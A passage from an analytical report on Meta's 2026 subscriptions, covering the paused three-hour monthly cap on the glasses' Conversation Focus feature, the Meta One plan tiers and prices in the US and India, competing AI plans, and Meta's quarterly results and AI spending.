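| Processing delay | Not published | 9.25 ms | 3.15 ms |

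Apple's AirPods also have a directional mode, according to the FDA's comparison. UploadVR's *Meta Glasses Get 'Conversation Focus' Early Access* nevertheless presented direction as the main difference, describing Meta's feature as amplifying only the voice in front and Apple's as a more general hearing aid. The AirPods' ear tip is a bigger difference, because it blocks some of the noise and leaves less direct sound to clash with the amplified voice. Someone who mainly wants to follow a conversation in a loud bar would probably do better with earbuds, if they don't mind wearing them at the table.

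## July 2026, Meta limits a glasses feature and then pauses the limit

At the end of June 2026, Meta began offering Conversation Focus to people outside its early-testing program. That same week, it set a limit of three hours a month for owners without Meta One Premium. Meta paused the limit less than four weeks later and may never have enforced it.

### Three notices in five days

On 26 June, David Woodland, a Meta employee, posted a list of the company's latest AI features on X. At the bottom, he wrote that Premium would give owners "expanded access to conversation focus and premium device support", as Hutchinson reported in *Meta will charge for access to advanced AI features* (2026). On 29 June, Meta used almost the same sentence in its release notes for version 26 of the glasses' software.

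Neither notice mentioned a limit. A separate entry for Conversation Focus in the release notes listed the 21 countries due to get it and didn't mention hours or payment. A careful reader might still have guessed that a limit was coming, since Meta couldn't expand access that was already unlimited.

The numbers appeared on a help page, in a change that Hutchinson dated to 30 June. The first news report, The Verge's *Meta is adding ridiculous ‘rate limits’ and a soft paywall*, described this as a quiet announcement, which seems fair. The terms were:

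- Every owner could use Conversation Focus free for 3 hours per calendar month.
- Premium subscribers could use it for 15 hours per billing cycle.
- Unused hours did not roll over.

"No subscription is required to use AI glasses," Meta wrote on the page, as quoted in Thurrott's *Meta Introduces Monthly Usage Limit for an Accessibility Feature*. People who ran out of free hours could upgrade or wait for the next month, which could mean waiting four weeks if they ran out on the 3rd. By contrast, Meta renewed the free limit for images and video every day.

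Meta called the cap a rate limit, a term software companies normally use for a cap on how often a customer can send requests to their servers. Such limits stop a few heavy users from slowing the service for everyone else. Conversation Focus doesn't need a server, so the term suggested a technical reason that didn't exist.

It is also unclear how many owners could have bought the extra hours. The Premium test Meta had announced for June covered Singapore, Guatemala and Bolivia, none of which was among the 21 countries getting Conversation Focus. Meta wrote that it was extending Meta One gradually. Until the plan reached the United States, an American who used up the three hours could not have bought more and would have had to wait.

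Meta promised subscribers "access to premium device support for your AI glasses" but did not define it in the help-page text quoted in 9to5Google's *Meta slaps a premium subscription on an existing smart glasses feature*. It could have meant faster replies, a person on the phone or help with repairs, so buyers had no way to judge what it was worth. Support was the part of the offer most like an ordinary subscription, because support staff cost money each time someone asks for help.

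### What an extra hour cost

Digital Trends' *Meta will now charge you for the best AI feature* calculated that, over a 30-day month, the free allowance came to 6 minutes a day and the paid one to 30 minutes. Android Authority pointed out that a few noisy work meetings or several dinners with friends could use up a month's free hours. A two-hour dinner would take two-thirds of them.

Premium added 12 hours to the free 3. Someone who subscribed only for Conversation Focus and used every minute would pay $19.99 ÷ 12, or about $1.67, for each extra hour. Most people would pay more, because the fee stayed the same however little they used. For someone who used h hours in a month, where h is more than 3 and no more than 15:

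cost per extra hour = $19.99 / (h − 3)

| Hours used in a month | Hours beyond the free 3 | Cost per extra hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | $19.99 |
| 6 | 3 | $6.66 |
| 9 | 6 | $3.33 |
| 15 | 12 | $1.67 |

Someone who had the feature on throughout one two-hour dinner out each week would use just under 9 hours in an average month. The free hours would cover a dinner and a half, and the rest would cost about $3.50 an hour, or $7 a dinner.

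These figures assign no value to the rest of Premium, so they overstate the cost of the hours for people who wanted the app extras or the AI allowance. Someone already willing to pay $7.99 for Core would have paid $12 more for Premium, or at most $1 for each of the 12 extra hours, with a larger AI allowance and the device support included.

Eighteen months of Premium cost about as much as the second-generation Ray-Ban Meta, which has Conversation Focus and cost $359 in June. At the glasses' launch price of $379, the equivalent was 19 months. Fifteen months of Premium cost $299.85, about the same as the $299 glasses Meta launched in June, but Conversation Focus doesn't work on those.

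The limit affected the heaviest users most. Someone who used Conversation Focus for two hours a day, at lunch and dinner, would run out of free hours in a day and a half. With Premium, the hours would last seven and a half days, leaving about three weeks without the feature. Meta didn't offer a plan with more hours than Premium.

### A limit without a server cost

The Verge's reporters tested whether Conversation Focus needed Meta's servers. According to virtual.reality.news, they turned off Wi-Fi and cellular data and put the phone in Airplane Mode, and the feature kept working. If a data center had been processing the voice, cutting the connection would have stopped the amplified sound.

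The result also matched Meta's statement at launch that the feature's processing ran on the glasses themselves. A test like this can't rule out other costs, such as storing usage statistics that the glasses upload later. But those would be tiny, and they wouldn't explain why a fourth hour should cost anything when the first three were free.

Digital Trends noted in early July that Meta hadn't said whether the feature used its infrastructure in some less obvious way. Meta could have answered the objection by naming such a cost, but in later press statements it defended the fee on other grounds.

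Hutchinson connected the fee to Meta's huge spending on AI infrastructure. That spending is a good reason for Meta to want subscription income in general, and money from glasses owners could help pay for data centers, but this doesn't make Conversation Focus expensive to provide.

The limit might even have added to Meta's costs, because Meta would have needed software to count the hours, check who had subscribed and turn the feature off at the right moment, including for people who were offline.

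Several critics compared the fee to BMW's attempt to charge drivers a subscription for heated seats already in their cars. Tom's Guide's *I already paid $300 for Meta’s smart glasses* made the comparison in early July. BMW later gave up because customers didn't accept paying to use equipment they already had, according to Subscription Insider's *Meta Pauses Subscription Limits for Smart Glasses Feature After Pushback*.

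The comparison with a heated seat is good but imperfect, because the seat needs almost no further work once it leaves the factory, while Meta wrote the software for Conversation Focus after it had sold many of the glasses and may have to keep improving it. A company can reasonably charge for new software that runs on an old device, just as people buy apps for phones they already own. But the offline test shows that Meta had no running cost to recover by counting hours.

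### Hearing loss and heavy use

Many reports called Conversation Focus an accessibility feature. The Tom's Guide writer had slight hearing problems and found it a real help in busy places and even in quiet conversations at home. At AWE 2026, a trade show for augmented reality, the writer met many people who used it because they were hard of hearing.

Ben Lovejoy argued in 9to5Mac's *Accessibility paywall on Meta Glasses ‘paused’ after condemnation* that some people may have bought the glasses specifically for this feature. He contrasted Meta with Apple, which has long said it doesn't look for a return on investment from accessibility features.

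Meta told 9to5Mac that it didn't consider Conversation Focus an accessibility feature because it had designed the feature for people with normal hearing. Its help page also says the feature is not a hearing aid and does not treat or compensate for hearing loss. Lovejoy called this distinction semantics, since some people struggle more than others to follow a conversation in a noisy room.

Meta's answer is accurate about what the feature is for, and the laboratory scores for people with typical age-related hearing loss were low. Someone with a serious hearing problem shouldn't rely on it. But the answer doesn't address the objection, which was about the people who were using the feature and would lose out from a limit whatever Meta had intended it for.

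It is much harder to say how many people depended on the feature. The evidence is one journalist's experience, that journalist's conversations at a trade show, and Lovejoy's reasonable guess about why people buy the glasses, none of which includes a number. Meta could estimate how much people use the feature, but its usage records wouldn't necessarily show who had trouble hearing.

Meta's main defense was that most people came nowhere near three hours of use a month, as it told The Verge, according to Android Authority. It also said the subscription was for power users who wanted more time along with the other benefits. Meta gave no usage figures, but the claim is plausible, since many owners probably try the feature once or twice and most people don't eat in loud restaurants every night.

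If Meta is right, the limit would not have affected most owners. It would have had the greatest effect on the people with the strongest reason to use Conversation Focus, because someone who needs help following a dinner conversation will leave it on all evening instead of turning it on occasionally. Some of Meta's power users were therefore likely to be the people critics wanted to protect.

A fairer plan could have exempted people who said they had trouble hearing, though Meta would then have been describing the feature as an aid for hearing loss, which it was careful not to do. Meta could also have given subscribers unlimited time. The 15-hour limit fits poorly with a plan for power users, because it restricted their use even after they had paid.

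### What buyers had already received

Lovejoy also complained that Meta had put a paywall on hardware after selling it. Owners had paid for the microphones, chips and speakers, and some had been using Conversation Focus since December or January. Virtual.reality.news reported that Meta hadn't mentioned a subscription when it introduced the feature in September 2025.

Meta could have pointed out that most owners had never had the feature, and that trying something free during a test isn't the same as buying it, but it doesn't seem to have done so. Until the end of June, the feature was available only through the Early Access Program, whose members try new features before general release. Meta's release notes for February 2026 still described it that way. For an owner in France or Japan, even three free hours a month would have been new.

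The complaint is strongest for people who bought the second-generation Ray-Ban Meta after September 2025, because Meta was using Conversation Focus to help sell the glasses. A reasonable buyer would have assumed that the price included it. People who bought an earlier pair, before Meta had announced the feature, had less reason to feel cheated, unless they had come to rely on it during early access. Anyone who bought after 30 June could have looked up the limit, but only if they knew which help page to read.

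Critics also worried about what Meta would limit next. Meta had written on the help page that owners got free monthly use of "certain features", and it told The Verge that the limit "currently" applied only to Conversation Focus. Lovejoy took this to mean that other AI features might follow. The Tom's Guide writer wondered whether Meta would put advertisements in the assistant's answers or charge for lenses that darken in the sun.

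Nothing suggests that Meta planned either of those, but the general worry was justified, because later in July the company confirmed that it intended to charge for more features. Owners couldn't know which of the glasses' current features would stay free, and that uncertainty made a $359 pair a somewhat worse purchase even for someone who never used Conversation Focus.

### The case for charging

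UploadVR gave the fullest defense of the fee, though it also thought the anger had a rational basis. It pointed out that many devices need a subscription for some features. PlayStation and Nintendo Switch owners pay for online multiplayer and cloud saves. Most smart home cameras need a subscription to recognize people, pets and vehicles, and many fitness trackers charge for their most advanced measurements.

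UploadVR itself noted that this comparison is weak because most of those features use the company's servers. Another difference is that someone buying a games console can find out that playing online costs extra before deciding whether to buy it, while many owners of Meta's glasses had already bought them when the fee appeared.

UploadVR also suggested that Meta wanted to recover its research costs. According to UploadVR, Conversation Focus came out of more than six years of work on "perceptual superpowers". This is a legitimate reason to charge, since a company that could never earn anything from such research would probably do less of it. But Meta has already paid those costs, and extra hours of use don't add to them, so a one-time price or a slightly higher price for the glasses could recover them just as well.

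Counting hours can benefit both Meta and its users, because light users keep the feature for free while people who value it more pay more. Newspapers similarly let everyone read a few free articles a month. But they don't normally limit how much subscribers can read, because each additional article they read costs the newspaper almost nothing. The same reasoning supports giving subscribers unlimited Conversation Focus. Meta may have copied the monthly allowances it used for images and video, where heavy use is expensive, or it may have wanted to leave room for a more expensive plan.

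The fee was also unlikely to bring in much money. EssilorLuxottica sold seven million pairs of AI glasses in 2025. If all of their owners had the feature, 2% of them wanted more than three hours a month, and half of those subscribed for that reason, Meta would have 70,000 subscribers paying about $240 a year, or $16.8 million in total. These percentages are invented, and not every pair has the feature. Reality Labs' operating loss in 2025 was more than a thousand times as large as that total. If Meta was right that most people came nowhere near the limit, the limit alone could hardly have made the glasses business sustainable.

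The limit makes more sense as a first attempt. UploadVR suggested at the time that Meta might be running an experiment, as it often has with prices, to gauge public reaction to paid features on the glasses. In late July, Meta called the plan a "subscription test", which supports this reading. The release notes hadn't used the word "test" for Conversation Focus, so Meta may have chosen it partly to make the retreat sound smaller. The plan could still have been a test, even if Meta chose the word for that reason, since Premium was in limited testing anyway.

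### The pause

Around 24 July, Meta spokesperson Tyler Yee told The Verge that the company had heard the feedback and was "pausing its subscription test for now" (*After backlash, Meta pauses plan to ‘rate limit’ its smart glasses*). Conversation Focus would stay free for early testers while Meta worked on "a better approach". Chen reported in *Meta walks back limits for its smart glasses' Conversation Focus feature* (2026) that a spokesperson also said the company was "still exploring all our options for the best approach".

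Meta paused only the fee for Conversation Focus. In the same statement, it said that "some premium features will be subscription-based over time" and that it wanted to get this one right. Techdirt's *Meta Backs Off Sloppy Gambit To Nickel-And-Dime AI Glasses Customers* (2026) concluded that owners of the glasses, which had cost between $300 and $800, should expect more attempts to charge them.

Yee also explained why Meta charges at all. Meta sells the glasses "at accessible prices" to reach as many people as possible, Yee said, and charging power users for more use of premium features lets it keep doing so and keep investing. Android Authority noted that this explanation was about the price of the hardware and left out cloud costs. In effect, Meta did not dispute its critics' central point.

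The explanation is coherent, since many companies sell a device cheaply and earn money from it afterwards. Reality Labs loses a lot of money, but its accounts don't show whether Meta sells its glasses below cost, because they combine the glasses with virtual-reality headsets and long-term research. A low price that depends on later fees is a fair bargain only if buyers know about the fees when they pay.

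Meta also faced more serious complaints about the glasses that summer. Techdirt wrote that people increasingly associated them with men recording women without consent, and that Meta had announced new limits on sharing footage from the glasses on Facebook and Instagram. 9to5Google reported that Meta had recently shipped facial recognition in the glasses while saying it had no plans to use it. Meta's reputation was already suffering, and it had little to gain from a long argument over a feature that, by its own account, few people used for three hours a month. That may have made it easier to pause the limit, though the only reason Meta gave was feedback.

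The outcome was worse for owners outside North America than the headlines suggested. In the June release notes, Meta had promised Conversation Focus to 21 countries, and its help page had offered every owner three free hours a month. After the pause, Meta listed the feature as free through early access in the US and Canada only, where people who had joined the program got unlimited use. Owners in Britain who had been waiting for the feature apparently had to keep waiting, without the three free hours.

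### Whether the limit ever took effect

Reports from early July differ on whether the limit had begun. The Verge wrote that Meta would "soon" limit the feature. Engadget's *Meta puts rate limits on its smart glasses' Conversation Focus feature* reported on 1 July that Meta had already applied the limit, and Digital Trends wrote that it started that month. The confusion probably came from Meta's help page, which described the feature as "currently available for free for 3 hours per month". That sounds like a rule already in force.

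The Verge's account deserves more weight because The Verge was in direct contact with Meta, while Engadget was summarizing The Verge's report and the help page. At the end of the month, The Verge again described the fee as something Meta had been planning, and Android Authority called the limit a proposal. None of these outlets described an owner whose glasses had stopped amplifying after three hours. If the limit had taken effect, someone would probably have complained publicly, given how much anger there was about it and that heavy users had more than three weeks to reach it.

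However, the word "pausing" suggests that the test had already started. Meta might have been enforcing the limit for a small group of accounts, or it might have meant that it was pausing its preparations. The limit most likely never took effect for owners in general.

### The limit in December 2026

As of early December 2026, Meta doesn't appear to have brought the limit back. Its clearest description of its position is still the late July help page, where it wrote that Conversation Focus was free but "may require a paid subscription in the future".

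There is less evidence from later on. In September, Meta's version 28 update added walking directions and Spatial Audio. Bonggolto's *Ray-Ban Meta glasses update makes them more useful on the go* mentioned Conversation Focus as a feature from an earlier update and reported no limit on it. A new charge would have been an obvious thing to mention, but the article was about what the update added.

In late November, Meta's description of Premium listed the three single-app plans and a larger AI allowance, but didn't mention the glasses, Conversation Focus or premium device support. This omission is weak evidence that Meta had removed the glasses benefits, because the list of Premium benefits that UploadVR published in July also left them out, while Meta was promising them on a separate page. Meta's July statement about the pause didn't cover premium device support, so subscribers may still have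 been entitled to it, though it's unclear what it included.

Meta plans to charge $150 for Hearing assist without a subscription, about the same as seven and a half months of Premium. Owners could therefore choose to pay once, an option Meta didn't offer for Conversation Focus.

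## August to December 2026, the plans go on general sale

On 15 September 2026, Meta put Meta One on general sale, with plans from $2.99 to $499 a month. Meta published how many Instagram posts could carry a link on each business plan, but not how many pictures or videos customers could generate on any plan.

### From Meta One Plus to Core

In late August, the app researcher Radu Oncescu posted images on Threads showing two packages labeled Meta AI Core and Meta AI Premium. In *Meta adds new AI subscription packages*, Hutchinson (2026) treated Core as a new middle option for people who wanted more AI but didn't need Premium.

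Core was almost certainly Meta One Plus renamed. It had the same contents and cost $7.99, the price The Next Web's *Meta is charging for its AI chatbot for the first time* gave for Meta One Plus in May.

Meta doesn't explain the new name on its plan pages, but it is harder to confuse with the single-app Plus plans. The Plus names still cause confusion. Hutchinson described the three plans as verification packages, but they provide extra app features. The verified badge comes with Meta Verified or one of the business plans.

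Meta also tried to attract people who use its apps for work. On 19 August it introduced a Mac app for Meta AI aimed at influencers and small businesses, according to Axios' *Meta's new Mac app helps influencers and small biz harness AI* (2026). The app can connect to Google Workspace and shows advertisers which of their promotions are working. The same month, business and creator subscribers learned they could list up to three locations on a profile and automatically invite people who had interacted with their posts to follow them. Social Media Today noted that Facebook and LinkedIn had offered such invitations for some time, and that little data existed on whether they helped.

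### The plans and prices of 15 September

Meta advertised more than 50 features at the launch, as Reuters' *Meta launches subscriptions with enhanced AI features* (2026) reported. The most expensive plans were new to most people, since the spring tests of business plans had stopped at $49.99. Bell's *Meta adds new subscription tiers for businesses, creators and 'AI power users'* (2026) gave the top price as $499.

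The table shows US launch prices and the benefits Meta listed in late November. The prices come from Ammon News' *Meta expands subscription push with new AI-focused plans* (2026), a reprint of TechCrunch's report. Edits is Meta's video-editing app.

| Plan | Price a month | AI allowance, in Meta's words | Main extras |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp Plus | $2.99 | None listed | Chat themes, app icons, more pinned chats |
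| Instagram Plus | $3.99 | None listed | Story tools, custom fonts and icons |
| Facebook Plus | $3.99 | None listed | Profile customization, extra reactions |
| Core | $7.99 | "More" | All three single-app plans |
| Premium | $19.99 | "Expanded" | Everything in Core |
| Essential | From $14.99 | "More" | Single-app extras, verified badge, impersonation protection, 3 TB for Edits projects |
| Advanced | From $49.99 | "Even more" | Links in 4 Instagram posts a month, account access for 4 other people, 1 support chat a month, 6 TB |
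| Expert | From $149 | "Expanded" | Links in 8 posts, access for 8 people, 5 support chats, 15 TB |
| Max | From $499 | "Maximum" | Links in 12 posts, access for 30 people, unlimited support chats, 30 TB |

Core and Premium are for personal accounts. A shop with an Instagram business account can't subscribe to either, so it must pay at least $14.99 to get a larger AI allowance. Governments, political bodies and politicians may not use the paid benefits.

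Max costs ten times as much as Advanced, but few of its benefits are ten times as large. A Max subscriber gets three times as many Instagram posts with links and five times the storage. Credits for Business Broadcasts, which are messages a business sends to many WhatsApp customers at once, rise tenfold, from 500 to 5,000. Max also includes a call with a Meta adviser once every six months, and six months of Max costs $2,994. For most small businesses, Max would only be worth considering if many people needed access to the account or if problems often required help from a human agent.

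Human support is one of the more valuable features in the table, because people whose accounts Meta has locked by mistake often struggle to reach anyone. The Advanced plan, at $49.99, includes one support chat a month. A shop owner who needs a second chat about the same problem may have to wait until the next month or pay three times as much for Expert.

### Paying for an unknown amount of AI

When TechCrunch asked how much AI use Core and Premium included, Meta declined to give exact limits because they could vary by "country, surface and system conditions". "Surface" is industry jargon for the app or device where someone uses a feature, and "system conditions" presumably means how busy Meta's servers are.

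Meta has a reasonable case for this kind of flexibility, because it has a fixed number of servers at any moment. A promise of 500 videos a month would be expensive to keep if millions of subscribers wanted them in the week before Christmas. But Meta could still publish a guaranteed minimum and give people more when demand was low. In September 2025, Google published daily limits for its Gemini app, which gave Google AI Pro subscribers 100 prompts with Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its leading model, and free users five. Google could change those numbers later, but customers could compare the plans before they paid.

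Without numbers, it is hard to choose even between Core and Premium. Premium costs 2.5 times as much, so it might seem to be the better deal if its allowance is more than 2.5 times as large. That is only right for someone who doesn't care about the app extras, which are the same in both plans. If the extras are worth v dollars a month to a buyer, then the AI in Core really costs $7.99 − v and the AI in Premium costs $19.99 − v. For Premium to be as cheap per picture, its allowance has to be larger than Core's by a factor of at least:

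($19.99 − v) / ($7.99 − v)

Someone who would have bought Instagram Plus anyway can set v at $3.99, and the factor is 4. For someone who would have bought WhatsApp Plus as well, v is $6.98 and the factor is almost 13. And a person who would have paid for both Instagram Plus and Facebook Plus gets Core's AI almost free, which no plausible Premium allowance can match. (Such a person might still want Premium, but only after running out on Core.)

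Comparing the personal plans with the creator plans is harder still. Meta uses the word "more" for both Core and Essential, and "expanded" for both Premium at $19.99 and Expert at $149. It may be using these words loosely. A professional video maker can't tell whether Essential, at $14.99, would generate more videos than Premium, or how many more they would get by moving up to Advanced.

A reviewer could subscribe to two plans and count how many pictures each allows. But if the limits vary as Meta says, the result might not hold for readers in another country, or for the same reviewer a month later. Anyone who gets a free trial can learn more by using it for their own projects. Reuters reported that Meta's early customers included people on trials, but Meta doesn't promise a trial to every buyer on its plan pages.

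Meta shows the price and the available benefits during sign-up, before the buyer pays. That screen is a better guide than any general list, because Meta warns that people may be able to subscribe to Premium without access to all of its features.

### Different prices in India

Meta discounted app extras heavily in India and Premium hardly at all, which may reflect how it values the different parts of a plan. The New Indian Express' *Meta introduces ‘Meta One’ unified subscription model across apps* (2026) reported that single-app plans started at ₹79 a month, with Core at ₹549 and Premium at ₹1,950. The cheapest single-app plan therefore costs about 26 rupees for each dollar of its US price, compared with 69 for Core and 98 for Premium.

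Computing costs are one likely reason. Chat themes are profitable at almost any price, but generating a video takes about as much computing in Mumbai as in Chicago, so Meta could lose money on the heaviest users of a deeply discounted Premium plan.

The business plans only partly fit this explanation. They also include AI, but Essential (₹639), Advanced (₹2,099) and the top plan (₹20,990) all work out at 42 or 43 rupees to the dollar. Meta may expect most businesses to use less of their AI allowance, or it may care more about signing up Indian shops, which also buy advertising and pay to message customers on WhatsApp.

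In the US, Core costs less than the three single-app plans together, and Meta describes it everywhere as a discounted bundle. In India, the three plans would cost about ₹290 together if their prices kept the same proportions to one another as in the US, and Core would cost nearly twice that. Indian subscribers to Core would then be paying mostly for the AI, so their numbers would be a better sign of demand for AI than American numbers. Premium costs about 3.6 times as much as Core in India, against 2.5 times in the US, so upgrading is a worse deal for Indian subscribers unless their Premium allowance is relatively larger.

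### Thinking mode and the glasses drop off the list

When Meta first offered the AI plans, longer reasoning in Thinking mode was one of their main selling points. The Decoder's *Meta One* mentioned it alongside extra computing power, and *Meta Enters Consumer AI Race With Paid Meta One Subscriptions* listed it for both personal plans. By late November, Meta gave only image and video work as examples of what the personal allowances covered.

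Meta's descriptions of Core and Premium don't mention extra reasoning, but that is weak evidence that Meta had stopped selling it. Meta introduces the examples with "such as", so the list isn't complete. According to Ammon News, subscribers at the launch could also use voice effects more often, and the descriptions don't mention those either.

Meta's help pages are also inconsistent, which suggests that Meta doesn't update them together. In late November, more than two months after the launch, its overview of the plans still had a notice that Meta One was in "limited testing". In the same overview, Meta wrote that it was working to let people sign up on the web, but in its description of Premium it wrote that they already could. The testing notice may be left over from the summer, or it could be accurate for some places, because Meta was still extending the plans to new countries and told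 readers who couldn't see them to wait.

Thinking mode may still count toward the allowance. Or Meta may have relaxed the limit on free use, which would leave subscribers little reason to pay for reasoning. The difference matters most to people who use Meta AI for homework or planning and don't want to make pictures. For them, Core or Premium is worth buying only if the sign-up screen mentions Thinking mode.

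The evidence is better for the glasses. At the end of June, Meta had promised Premium subscribers extra hours of Conversation Focus and premium device support, then in July it paused the limit on Conversation Focus. Reuters reported that on 15 September the company said Meta One would expand to its AI glasses "soon". A company wouldn't normally say that about a benefit customers already had, so Premium probably went on general sale without any glasses benefits, including device support.

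In late November, someone buying Premium for Ray-Ban Metas would have been relying on Meta's promise of future support for the glasses. This doesn't show that Meta took device support away from people who had subscribed during the summer test. It also doesn't show that Meta had given up on charging owners of the glasses, since it still planned to include Hearing assist in Meta One.

### Which Muse models cost money

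Meta's paid plans give subscribers more use of some of its Muse models. As far as its plan pages show, no Muse model is available only to subscribers.

Ordinary conversation with Meta AI is free. Meta said at the launch that the core functions of its apps and "basic Meta AI usage" would stay free. It didn't define "basic", but quick replies in Instant mode never counted toward the limits in the test, and nothing in the September plans suggests that they do now.

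Subscribers can make more use of the generators Muse Image and Muse Video, and of Restyle, an AI tool for changing the look of photos and videos in Instagram Stories. Meta describes the paid allowance as "more" use, which implies that some use remains free.

Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full came out in October, after the plans had gone on sale. Meta's descriptions of Core and Premium don't mention either model, so a subscription doesn't guarantee access to Meta's most capable models. This is unusual because AI companies often promote paid plans mainly by offering their best model. Meta might add Muse Wonder to the plans later, perhaps to give people a reason to choose Premium over Core.

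The plan pages do not mention the personal agent, also called Muse, either. Meta lists neither access to it nor a larger allowance as a benefit of Core or Premium. In May, Meta's head of subscriptions had described selling agents to consumers as a goal, but Meta One still did not include them in December.

Businesses can already pay for more use of Meta Business Agent, which answers customers' questions at any hour in the customer's own language. More than a million businesses were using it on WhatsApp and Messenger, according to WhatsApp Business' *Introducing Meta Business Agent AI*. Each higher tier of the business plans includes more of its replies. Meta calls Facebook's Creator assistant, which advises creators based on how their posts perform, "free to start", and the business and creator plans provide more use.

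A business can also tell more easily than a consumer whether the extra use is worth paying for. If a bakery gets 40 messages a night asking about opening hours and birthday cakes, the owner can see how many the agent answered and how many led to an order. But Meta's list doesn't show how many replies $14.99 buys.

### What the same money buys elsewhere

Core's price of $7.99 a month was close to what two larger AI subscription businesses already charged. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Go in the US in January 2026 at $8 a month, and Google launched Google AI Plus there the same month at $7.99. At the time of the first tests, The Next Web described Meta's $7.99 plan as half the price of ChatGPT Plus, but it was about 40% of the price, and ChatGPT Go is a closer match.

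For that money, ChatGPT Go offered more messages, file uploads and images than free ChatGPT. Google AI Plus offered more use of Gemini and 200 GB of storage, shared with Gmail and Google Photos. Core's advantage is the app extras, which neither competitor can sell. Core suits someone who uses Instagram a lot and wants to make pictures there. Someone who mainly wants a better chatbot has less reason to choose it, because Meta doesn't promise a better model and may not include longer reasoning.

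Like Meta, OpenAI has shown ads to people on a cheap plan. It began testing them for ChatGPT Go subscribers in February 2026.

Premium faces tougher competition. ChatGPT Plus, Google AI Pro and Anthropic's Claude Pro have each cost about $20 a month in the US. ChatGPT Plus and Claude Pro include agents that write and run code, and Google AI Pro puts Gemini into Gmail and Google Docs. Many subscribers can justify the price by the work these plans save them. Premium mostly lets subscribers make more pictures and videos than Core does, and a buyer can't check how many more. At this price, Meta needs customers who want to make a lot of pictures and videos inside its apps.

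The Decoder observed that Meta had adopted the model OpenAI and Google use, in which people pay for more computing. But while OpenAI built its subscriptions around a chatbot that people had sought out, Meta put its assistant in front of people who had opened WhatsApp to talk to someone else.

### How people received the launch

EMARKETER's *Meta AI’s paid tiers test whether ubiquity can translate into adoption* reported that nine in ten US internet users had heard of Meta AI, but only 28.3% had tried it. It questioned whether Meta could persuade people that the assistant was worth paying for. The gap between awareness and use was behind much of the doubt about the plans.

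The survey may understate use somewhat, since people can type a question into Instagram's search bar without noticing that Meta AI has answered it, but these people are unlikely to subscribe anyway. The subscription could succeed even though few people have tried the assistant, because Meta needs only a small share of its users to pay. But Meta still has to interest most Americans in the free assistant before it can sell them a better one.

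The most quoted response came from the horror writer Joe Hill, who suggested on Threads that Meta should pay him and leave out the AI. TechRadar's *Can we work out a deal where you pay ME* took up the joke and asked whether Meta One was the opposite of what people wanted. One writer's joke is poor evidence of public opinion, and Meta had already counted 15 million subscriptions and trials by the launch. But Hill did identify an option that none of the listed plans offers, removing Meta AI from the apps, and some people would probably pay for it.

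TechCrunch called the range of plans somewhat confusing, which is fair, since there are nine of them, "Plus" refers to three different products, and two separate groups of plans include AI. A person who wants one extra feature may have to look through all nine, then find that the feature isn't available in their country.

Creators had a more serious worry, that Meta might show their posts to fewer people if they didn't pay, in order to push them into subscribing. BGR asked about this before the launch, but there is no evidence that Meta has done it deliberately. However, Advanced gives subscribers a chance to be featured in other people's Facebook feeds and makes their profiles easier to find in search. People look at a limited number of posts a day, so when Meta moves a subscriber's post up, someone else's moves down. Other creators will hardly notice if only a few pay, but if most do, the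 $49.99 becomes an ordinary cost of reaching an audience, and those who can't afford it fall behind even though posting is still free.

Meta has assured people that they won't have to pay to use Facebook or WhatsApp, but an advertising business was never likely to charge for them. Its assurance that "basic" AI use will stay free is weaker. Meta can keep to it while lowering the number of free pictures, and users would find it hard to prove a change because Meta has never published that number.

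## What the plans earn and what Meta's AI costs

Meta doesn't publish what Meta One earns. It reports subscription revenue together with the fees businesses pay to message customers on WhatsApp, a total of $1.01 billion in the second quarter of 2026. In the same three months, Meta's capital expenditure was $31.08 billion, mostly for data centers and servers.

### Three quarters of accounts

The first-quarter figures below are Meta's first-half results minus its second-quarter results, both of which Meta (2026) reported in July. Most of the third-quarter figures come from *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, Gerut's (2026) report on the October results. Free cash flow is the cash a business brings in minus its capital expenditure.

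| 2026, in billions | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $56.3 | $60.8 | $64.6 |
| Operating income | $22.9 | $18.8 | $13.0 |
| Capital expenditure | $19.8 | $31.1 | $34.9 |
| Free cash flow | $12.4 | $0.8 | −$2.1 |
| Non-advertising app revenue | $0.88 | $1.01 | $0.8 to $1.9 (estimate) |

The last figure is an estimate from Meta's other numbers. *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元* (杨, 2026) reports that the apps' total revenue for the quarter was $64.16 billion. Meta showed 10% more ads than a year earlier and charged 14% more for each. Those increases would raise the previous year's advertising revenue of $50.08 billion to about $62.8 billion, which leaves about $1.4 billion for everything else. The range is so wide because Meta rounds both percentages.

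Meta's non-advertising revenue grew 73% year over year in the first quarter, when the company had barely begun testing the new plans, and 73% again in the second, when it started selling the single-app plans worldwide. Subscriptions therefore made little visible difference before July. Core and Premium went on general sale only two weeks before the end of the third quarter, so the fourth-quarter accounts are the first that could show much of their effect.

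Meta has raised its forecast for 2026 capital expenditure three times. The range it gave in January with its 2025 results was already far above what it spent in 2025.

| Forecast made in | Capital expenditure for 2026 | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| January | $115–135 billion | $125 billion |
| April | $125–145 billion | $135 billion |
| July | $130–145 billion | $137.5 billion |
| October | $135–145 billion | $140 billion |

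Meta had spent $85.8 billion by the end of September. To fall within its October range, it has to spend another $49 billion to $59 billion in the fourth quarter, at least 40% more than in any earlier quarter of 2026.

### How much of the fall in profit was due to AI

Third-quarter operating income fell 37%, from $20.5 billion to $13.0 billion, because Meta recorded a $9.89 billion charge for a settlement with a group of state attorneys general over the safety of young users. Without the charge, operating income would have been $22.9 billion, 11% more than a year earlier.

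That doesn't mean AI cost Meta nothing, because revenue grew 26% and profit would normally have grown with it. If Meta had kept the 40% operating margin of a year before, it would have made about $25.9 billion. It made $12.9 billion less than that, and the shortfall divides into two parts:

- $9.9 billion from the settlement
- $3.0 billion because other costs grew faster than revenue

AI could explain only the $3.0 billion, and perhaps not all of it. Meta also set aside an undisclosed amount for a $25 billion penalty in New Mexico, according to *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows* (Rijo, 2026). A judge there imposed the penalty over the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, and Meta plans to appeal. If the reserve counted against the third quarter, some of the $3.0 billion was a legal cost too.

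The second quarter was similar on a smaller scale. Operating income fell 8%, but that includes $2.40 billion of legal charges and $1.18 billion of severance for job cuts in May. Without them, operating income would have risen about 9%, while revenue rose 28%.

Meta doesn't report AI as a separate cost, but its research and development spending rose from $12.9 billion to $21.7 billion in the second quarter, more than half of the total increase in costs. Reality Labs, the glasses and virtual-reality division, can't be the main reason, since its operating loss hardly changed. Most of the increase in research and development probably went to AI researchers and the computers they use.

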